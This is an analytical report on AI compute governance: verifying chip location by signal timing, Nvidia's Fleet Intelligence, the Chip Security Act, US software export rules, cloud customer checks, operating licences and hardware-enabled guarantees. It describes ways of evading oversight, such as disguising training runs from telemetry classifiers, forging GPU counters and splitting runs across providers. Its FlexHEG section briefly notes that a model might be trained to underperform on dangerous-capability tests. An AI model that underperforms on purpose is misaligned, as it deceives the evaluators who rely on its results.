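A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables wind, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These all increase the round-trip time t, which widens the circle, but the chip is still inside it. An operator who deliberately delays the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer.

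Suppose Nvidia keeps a server in Singapore and a customer says its GPUs are in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the GPUs are within 200 km and can't be in China. If it takes 45 milliseconds, they could be as far away as Beijing, but they could also be in Johor on a congested network, so a slow reply only gives an inspector a reason to look further.

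Using more servers narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose two servers 300 km apart each get a reply from the chip in two milliseconds. Each reply places the chip within 200 km of that server, in a circle of about 126,000 square kilometres. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, or about a seventh of either circle.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on a report in Tech Times. Under the formula, that distance corresponds to a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds, including any time the chip spends preparing its answer. Approaching that accuracy would require a trusted server nearby and a very direct connection. The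 method can usually tell countries apart, which matters most for export controls, but not neighbouring data centres. Even at its best, it could not reliably tell central Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

The physical limit also rests on assumptions. Radio links and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km rather than 100 km for each millisecond of round trip. The secret key must still be inside the chip, and the server must be where the inspector thinks it is. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake an approved location. A machine without an internet connection can't respond at all.

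It is unclear how much Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on timing. In December 2025 the technology site Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, described software that would estimate a chip's location from its response times to Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Nvidia now advertises that customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify location, but its May 2026 technical post doesn't mention response times.

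### Where a chip is, how busy it is and what it is computing

Current tools answer these three questions unequally.

| Question | What current tools supply | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the chip? | A reported location and IP address; response times, where someone measures them, can limit the distance | Chips that nobody enrolled or that have gone offline |
| How busy is it? | Detailed readings of activity, power, memory and traffic, in near real time | Whether one project or many are using it |
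| What is it computing? | Hints from the type of arithmetic and the traffic between chips | The model, the code, the data and the purpose |

The readings on activity are good enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a cluster has done:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of time active × seconds

If 10,000 GPUs can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and their tensor cores are active 40% of the time, they will perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If all of those operations went into training one general-purpose model, it would pass the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But the total would be the same if ten companies each rented 1,000 of the GPUs, and each company would then reach only about a tenth of the threshold.

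An analyst could learn a little more from the type of arithmetic. The agent separately records activity in double precision, which scientific simulations often use, and in several formats common in AI. One of these is integer arithmetic on the tensor cores, which Nvidia associates with running models whose numbers developers have rounded to save memory. Heavy, steady traffic between thousands of GPUs would suggest they are training a single large model, though serving large models also produces heavy traffic. An analyst could probably tell a weather simulation from AI work, and might guess whether a cluster was training or serving, but couldn't tell from these records whether the model was being used to design proteins or write advertisements.

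Nvidia's driver handles every kernel that runs on its GPUs, so the company could in principle collect more than it does. Its documented list of readings doesn't include the model or code being run. Collecting that information would also conflict with Nvidia's confidential computing product, which encrypts a customer's data so that even the server's owner can't read it. Nvidia developed its GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, so the same technology that makes a chip's identity more trustworthy can also make its work harder to inspect.

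A location check also cannot establish who is using a chip, as CSET notes. A Chinese company could rent GPUs that stay in Malaysia, and those GPUs would pass every test of identity and location. The US government addressed that case separately, with a November 2026 rule on remote access.

### From optional product to requirement

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) first described the location feature on 9 December 2025. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately as an optional update that customers could install. Nvidia publicly announced the monitoring service soon afterwards, emphasising uptime, energy use and early detection of faults. It called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed". It also denied that its GPUs contain hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Chinese officials had questioned the company about such features.

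An optional tool is of limited use against smuggling, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time. A smuggler can decline to install it. Nvidia nevertheless released the service to all data centre customers in May 2026 and kept it optional.

Pressure on the company grew during the year. In June 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasted recent smuggling indictments with an earlier claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The letter also cited an allegation by Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue, partly through smuggling. (Culper is a short-seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls.)

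In November, Nvidia began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Companies could still refuse if they gave up that status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for all non-US neoclouds, which are specialist companies that rent out AI chips. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

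Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 data centre GPUs but did not give the size of the whole fleet. This is probably a small share of the fleet, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of well over a million H100s a year earlier, and even the newest GPUs are each equivalent to only a few H100s.

Nvidia's announcement left out much of what would determine whether the requirement works. It gave no start date. It also did not list the chips covered, and a neocloud with only H100s could install the agent and still be unable to provide attestation. Nvidia did not say what happens to a neocloud that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside an audit. The announcement also did not mention foreign buyers other than neoclouds, such as universities or companies with their own data centres, and a smuggler could try to pose as one of those.

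Legitimate buyers have a good reason to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced more compliance requirements, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

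In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company's Fleet Intelligence tool would help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He called for industry and government to work together on the problem.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its own requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require some form of verification for covered chips from any maker.

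The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques that were feasible when the bill became law.

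The bill defines a mechanism broadly, including software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and lists a periodic audit at the buyer's site as one example. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the options as inspections, location signals from the chips, and attestations by companies, which are declarations rather than the cryptographic attestations that a GPU produces. Rehman reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose among the options, with any one being enough. On that reading, the department could carry out the law without location software.

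Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors came. That criticism seems right, and it is some reason to combine inspections with software that reports between them. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait given the speed of AI progress, although the department could act before that deadline.

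In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled them saying, "yeah, of course we can do this".

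Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But the account became more believable less than three weeks after the interview, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips. The company would now find it hard to argue that it can't build such a tool.

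The association's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against someone who is trying to hide. A system can work well for a customer who installs the agent and stays online, yet fail to find a chip hidden in an isolated data centre. Nobody has published a test of Fleet Intelligence against determined smugglers. Nvidia has therefore not publicly demonstrated the "reliable verification" that the bill promises, though the bill's wording on practicability would let the Commerce Department accept less.

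As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill.

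## Can access to the software be withheld or made conditional?

Knowing where a chip is gives an overseer little power over its owner unless the overseer can also withhold something the owner needs. The US government can try to withhold software through export law, and Nvidia can try to do so through licence terms and product design. Both struggle to withhold a program that people have already downloaded, but they can more easily withhold things a user has to keep coming back for, such as rented computing or a driver for the next generation of chips.

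### Which software the export rules cover

The US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces. Under these rules, a company that offers a program for download abroad is exporting it. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS sorts items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most powerful AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

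The software that runs these chips has no such clear entry. Base's *ECCN 3D001*, which reproduces the official heading, covers software for the "development" or "production" of 3A090 chips, and Base's *ECCN 4D090* shows the same limit for computers. A program for designing or manufacturing the chip would qualify, but developers need CUDA to use the chip, and neither heading mentions use. ECCN 3D991 does cover software for the "use" of some less powerful chips, but that software is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which don't by themselves require a licence for China.

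Encryption controls provide another route, since many accelerators can encrypt data and the encryption entries cover software for the "use" of equipment. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs, to cover products that belong in another category but perform like a controlled AI chip. Two of the nine, 5D002 and 5D992, are for software. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, these paragraphs cover encryption software that meets "the performance parameters in 3D001 for 3A090.a". This is hard to apply to a driver, since a program has no processing speed of its own. But the entry for 4A090 computers refers readers to these paragraphs for associated software, so BIS presumably meant them to cover some software, and drivers or firmware for accelerators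 with encryption seem the most likely candidates.

Exporters usually classify their own products. Nvidia publishes its answers in a lookup tool, NVIDIA's *Export Regulations*, but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

Even controlled software may qualify for an exception. Casemine's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) describes one that authorises exports of operating software, bug fixes and mass-market programs. BIS restricts the use of exceptions for advanced AI chips and their software. A government that wanted to block updates would have to make sure this exception did not apply to them.

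The EAR briefly had an entry for AI models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry.

### Open-source code and free downloads

Published software is outside the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. PyTorch and Triton meet this test, and the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that most open-source code does too. The exemption applies no matter who downloads the code, so it covers Huawei even though the company is on the Entity List.

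Encryption code has extra conditions left over from the export controls of the 1990s. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, public source code that implements a standard method is exempt automatically. If the method is non-standard, the developers must first email the government. This is a small burden for an AI framework.

CUDA is a harder case because anyone can download it for free, but Nvidia restricts its redistribution. The licence for Nvidia's HPC SDK, a package of compilers and libraries, requires developers to prohibit their users from redistributing the run-time files. Read literally, § 734.7 would not exempt software with such a restriction. But *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives "mass market software available as a free download" as a common example of a publicly available item. If BIS's broader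 reading also applies to CUDA, BIS can't require a licence for any version that Nvidia offers to the public, and a government would first have to persuade Nvidia to end public downloads or amend § 734.7. If the literal reading is right, BIS could impose a licence requirement now.

BIS can also restrict what Americans do. Under § 744.6, they need a licence to support certain activities, such as the manufacture of advanced chips in China, even when the items they supply are outside the EAR. Writing code for PyTorch would not ordinarily be one of those activities.

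| Layer | Position under US export law | What the government could restrict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework and open compilers (PyTorch, Triton) | Published, so outside the EAR | Almost nothing without changing § 734.7 |
| Nvidia's libraries and closed compilers (cuBLAS, ptxas) | Unclear, because they are free but their licences limit redistribution | Future versions, most easily if Nvidia stopped offering them publicly |
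| Driver and firmware | Equally unclear, and possibly controlled as encryption software | Future versions and support for particular customers |
| Accelerator | Controlled under 3A090 or 4A090 | Exports, re-exports and transfers abroad |

The law and Nvidia's technical control are therefore both strongest at the bottom of the stack. A lawful restriction on software would mostly have to apply to future versions.

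### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in a foreign data centre even if selling it the same chips required a licence. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS also considered that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export, provided that the foreigner couldn't download the program and received no code or licence key.

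The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap by attaching a condition to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. Because of the risk of smuggling, it also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

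"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

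and the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is small next to a frontier training cluster, but it would still leave most university-sized projects alone.

A customer could try to stay under the limit by splitting its work among several sites. BIS anticipated this, and counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as a single system. It is less clear how officials would detect a company that rents from unconnected providers under different names. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that some experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower if a developer could split a job across ten clusters. Enforcing a lower threshold would require collecting more data about customers who have done nothing wrong.

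The rule also covers data centres that bought their chips before it existed. An operator that starts supplying significant computing to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for someone else. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The penalty works because data centres will want to buy more chips.

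A cloud operator that decides to comply can easily cut off a customer. Tang and Tran note that cloud companies already meter use for billing and can in principle revoke access in real time. The customer then loses the chips, the driver and the libraries at once. However, a customer who has already copied a trained model out of the data centre can still run it elsewhere. A downloaded program, by contrast, keeps running on the user's own machine without anyone's continuing consent.

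The government still has to identify the customer, and Tang and Tran describe Chinese users who hid behind intermediaries. The rule also seems to leave a gap inside the United States, where a cloud company can buy chips without exporting them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export control authority to cloud services directly. For chips sold to China itself, the government has used licence conditions. The January 2026 policy that allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 requires buyers to disclose their prospective remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, but American officials have few ways to check compliance in China.

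### The chip-design software ban of 2025

The clearest recent case of the US government withholding software from China involved electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which engineers use to design chips. Three suppliers dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German company. Chinese state media put their combined share of China's market at over 70%.

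BIS already controlled the most advanced of these tools. ECCN 3D006 covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the newest manufacturing processes. Other entries cover tools for combining several pieces of silicon in one package (3D992.b) and for designing chips made with multipatterning, which prints finer features by exposing a layer more than once (3D993.b). Ordinary design software fell under 3D991, a lightly controlled entry, and most Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

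In late May 2025, BIS changed this by writing to each of the three suppliers, without issuing a public rule or asking for comments. Cadence told investors that its letter, received on 23 May, required a licence for software in 3D991 if any party to the deal was in China. Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services, and withdrew its financial forecasts. On 2 July, the US lifted the restriction as part of a trade deal in which China was to ease its own controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. The suppliers restored access within days.

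The episode shows how quickly the US government can restrict software it had barely controlled before. It could send Nvidia the same kind of letter about CUDA, if CUDA is subject to the EAR. But design software is much easier to withhold than CUDA, which has millions of users, many of them anonymous, and needs no licence key. Makers of design software sell it under contract to a fairly small number of known companies, usually with licence keys that expire. A December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified the controls on keys that let people use items such as software tools, so a supplier can't treat issuing a new key as a formality.

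Six weeks was too short to show how a lasting ban would affect Chinese chip designers. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or more, and customers with unexpired license keys could presumably keep using the software without updates or support. The effects on the supplier were easier to see. In September 2025, Synopsys reported disappointing results, which it blamed partly on the restrictions for disrupting new projects in China. Its shares fell by about a third in a day.

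A broader threat followed in October, the day after China announced new controls on rare earths. President Trump said the US would restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November, alongside an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The administration never published a definition of critical software, so companies couldn't tell whether it would include CUDA, office programs or the operating systems on Chinese laptops. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce on 30 October, and the controls never took effect. In both episodes the US used software as leverage in a dispute about minerals. That may have been good bargaining, but it makes software restrictions harder to present as a settled policy on AI.

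### What suppliers write into their licences

A supplier can set conditions that export law doesn't. NVIDIA's licence for customers trying out its software limits them to an agreed purpose and requires them to provide information on request to show that they are complying (NVIDIA, 2024). An AI safety condition could in principle use the same wording.

In the best-known example of conditional access, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce gaming card driver in December 2017 to forbid data centre use, except for blockchain processing. Gaming cards cost far less than Nvidia's data centre products, so the company had an obvious commercial reason for the change. It said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards on a small scale.

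The licence condition depends on customers choosing to obey it, because the driver works just as well in a data centre. A large cloud company has good reason to comply, since it has a reputation to protect and needs Nvidia's cooperation. Other customers may ignore the condition. In late 2023, workshops in China were taking apart GeForce RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilding them to fit AI servers. To enforce its licence, Nvidia would have had to identify the users and sue them, probably in a Chinese court.

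Another Nvidia product, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, enforces its own licence. Each virtual machine has to obtain a licence from a server. If it fails to get one, it still starts at full speed, but the software slows it down after a while. Researchers have proposed building a similar requirement into AI chips, as an operating licence that the owner would have to renew.

Nvidia can also make support conditional. The company has said that it services only authorised products, which gives buyers some reason to avoid smuggled ones. The EAR also prohibit anyone from servicing an item that they know was exported illegally. However, BIS has been cautious about disrupting systems that are already running. In May 2026 it issued guidance on the licences that Chinese-headquartered companies need for advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance allowed "bona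 fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", without defining which operators were bona fide.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia went beyond licence terms and made its gaming cards slower at mining the cryptocurrency Ether. Miners were buying so many of the cards that gamers couldn't find any in the shops. The driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, checked for signs of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half when it found them. Games and other programs ran normally. Nvidia also began selling miners separate cards without the limit.

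A miner could have defeated a simple check in the driver by installing a modified driver, so Nvidia had the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticate one another. Replacing one part would then not be enough. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, but did not slow down cards it had already sold. The limit held back miners for a time, but outside programmers eventually found ways around it.

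This remains a useful precedent because Nvidia shipped products that treated one use differently from others. But mining was unusually easy to single out because every miner of Ether ran the same public algorithm, which reads from memory in a distinctive pattern. A driver designed to slow dangerous AI training would have to distinguish many different programs from harmless ones built largely from the same matrix multiplications. Limiting something general, such as the speed at which chips exchange data, would be more practical, but it would also slow legitimate users.

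Legislators have been wary of features that throttle or disable chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early version of the Chip Security Act would have had officials study whether chips could be throttled, but would have prohibited features that disabled them without due process.

### How slowly withheld updates take effect

Suppose a government and Nvidia agreed to stop supplying updates to a particular user. The user's programs would still run on the existing chips at the same speed as the day before. The cost would come from missing later improvements. If updates make the same hardware faster by a fraction g each year, a user cut off for t years loses this share of the performance then available:

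loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)ᵗ

If performance improves by 20% a year, an up-to-date user is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast after two years. A user without updates has 1 ÷ 1.44, or about 69%, of that performance, a loss of about 31%. The loss is only 17% after one year and takes nearly four years to reach 50%.

A loss of 31% matters to a large developer, because a company with 10,000 chips would need another 4,400 to match a rival with as many chips and current software. But withholding updates is a poor way to stop a training run that will finish in three months. The estimate also assumes that the company gets none of the improvements elsewhere, but its engineers could write faster kernels or adopt open-source ones, and someone abroad could send them a copy of Nvidia's new libraries.

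Other problems would build up more gradually. The user would stop receiving security fixes, and ready-made versions of new frameworks would eventually require a newer driver. Engineers could often adapt the framework to the old driver, but they would have to keep doing it.

Users depend much more heavily on software support for new chips. Each new generation of GPU needs a driver that supports it, so a user with a new chip and only old software can't do any useful work with the chip.

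Under Nvidia's current practice, though, a smuggler can download the new driver, and one copy can work on every smuggled chip of that generation. To use this dependence on drivers, Nvidia would have to supply them only to approved customers and tie each copy to particular chips, so that a leaked copy would not work on others. That would burden millions of legitimate users unless Nvidia confined it to data centre products. It would also not affect chips already in use with working drivers, so the restriction would take effect only as owners replaced their hardware.

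## Could the same dependence serve AI safety, and who would use it?

The US government has mostly used its hold over chips and software to keep computing power from China, which is a different goal from making AI development safe. To deny China advanced chips, officials need to know who owns or rents them. Safety oversight would apply to whoever trains the most powerful models, and most of those companies are American and can buy as many chips as they can afford. The November 2026 rule on remote access limits what a Malaysian data centre can rent to a Chinese company, but it puts no conditions on a training run at OpenAI. The goal of the export controls is also unsettled. Tang and Tran saw mixed signals in January 2026, when the government reopened H200 sales to China while Congress considered restricting access to advanced chips through the cloud.

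A safety overseer would want to know when a developer starts a large training run, how much computing the run uses and whether anyone independent has audited the developer. It would also want a way to stop the run. Governments have already asked for some of this information. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both governments relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

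### Reports from frameworks and drivers

Software could report computing use automatically. PyTorch already includes a tool that counts a model's operations, but the framework is open source, so a developer who wanted to hide a run could delete the reporting code. The driver is harder to replace, and its readings already show a good deal about what a GPU is doing.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such readings are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. None of the readings contains the developer's code, data or model. The 1,404 runs included training, inference (using a finished model) and other work such as simulations and video processing. A classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

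Training is recognisable partly because it takes more energy than running a finished model. A finished model processes a piece of text with one forward pass through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is roughly three times as high. A developer can spread this extra work out or mix it with other work, but can't train the model without it.

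Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier averaged about 95% on kinds of disguise that were new to it, and it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, the case closest to a frontier run. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. Two months earlier, Ansari had noted that nobody had systematically tested this kind of classifier against deliberate evasion.

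False alarms are a bigger problem than the headline accuracy suggests. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 jobs that should not involve training, and 100 of them secretly do. At the study's rates, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 300 of the others, so three quarters of the alarms would be false. An alarm could therefore justify questioning the operator but not penalizing them.

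The method also requires readings that nobody has tampered with. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that monitoring GPUs on machines their owner controls would require protected counters, signed reports and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Someone who rents GPUs in the cloud usually can't alter the readings, because the cloud provider controls the host. The method is therefore much closer to being usable on rented chips than on a lab's own.

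Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need the counters. An overseer sends the GPU a puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the response. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer to respond. But the puzzles use computing time and power, and the researchers describe the results as indications of use rather than proof.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

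Banks have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out computing. Providers would verify customers' identities, add up the computing each customer used, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Only customers above a threshold would face these checks.

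Providers can work out computing use from the chip-hours on their bills. If a training run achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, then

operations per chip-hour ≈ 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸

and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That is 30,000 H100s working for 97 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $140 million, which a provider could hardly overlook.

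Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, add that providers could probably use basic technical data to tell large-scale training from inference. But providers could not check which data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. A provider could require an auditor's certificate before renting out more than a certain amount of computing, though it would have to trust that the certificate was accurate.

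A cloud provider could also stop a run by cutting off access, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim also argue that easy cloud access keeps developers reliant on American software such as Nvidia's and gives them less reason to build their own.

Developers could stay under the threshold by dividing a run among several providers, as they could with the export rule on remote access. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to compare records to detect this, and Egan and Heim want the US government to explain how they could do so without breaking antitrust law. A scheme would also have to cover companies that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use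 like a customer's, so that a lab couldn't avoid the rules by being its own provider.

### Time-limited operating licences

An operating licence would let an overseer stop a run on chips that the developer owns. Each chip would work only while it had a valid licence, and the overseer could stop it by declining to issue a new one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

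The regulator would issue each licence as a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and sign it with a secret key. When the chip started, its firmware would check the signature, the identity number, and that the licence number was higher than any used before, so that the owner couldn't reuse an old licence. The chip would count down the allowance as it worked, and halt at zero until it received a new licence. It wouldn't need an internet connection, because the owner could carry the file to the machine.

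Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last roughly a week at about 1.7 billion cycles per second. A run could therefore continue for up to a week after the regulator decided to stop it, or longer if the owner had saved up licences. Petrie suggests regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Shorter licences would stop a run sooner, but a brief failure in the licensing system could then halt legitimate work.

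The firmware version might not need new hardware. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 already checks firmware signatures and blocks a return to older versions, and Petrie estimated that engineers could develop a robust version in about six months. It is harder to get owners to install an update that gives someone else power over their chips. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

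Dependence on Nvidia's software matters most here, because Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A government could write the rules for licences, but it would need Nvidia to implement them.

An owner with enough skill could still tamper with the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of small security circuits into new chips. Each circuit would check its own licence and control a small but necessary part of the chip's work, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging anything else. Petrie estimates that one circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 may not be enough once designers add protection against known attacks, though even circuits several times larger would take up little of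 the chip.

Nvidia strongly opposes such features. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company calling a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia's David Reber compares it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. A thief with the regulator's key could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually disable all of them. Petrie proposes keeping several backups and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Requiring several approvals makes theft harder, but it also gives more people the power to hold up a legitimate licence.

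The Chip Security Act is mainly about where chips are and would not create operating licences. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the provision the page cites only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An operating licence can only allow a chip to run or stop it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let a chip enforce more detailed rules and prove facts about its work to outsiders. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second chip, the guarantee processor, placed so that it can inspect all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both chips. If someone broke into it, the device would erase its secret keys, and some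 versions would also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processors would count the operations on their own chips, sign the counts and send them to one another. Together they could produce a signed statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design.

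Guarantee processors could also confirm that a developer had run a required safety test, or pause a large run until the developer had done so. Of the four proposals, this comes closest to checking an audit by technical means. But a developer might train its model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

The design leaves open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. A guarantee processor could also require a firmware update, say every three months, and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. This would let the rules change as AI does, but whoever approves the updates would have much the same power as an issuer of operating licences.

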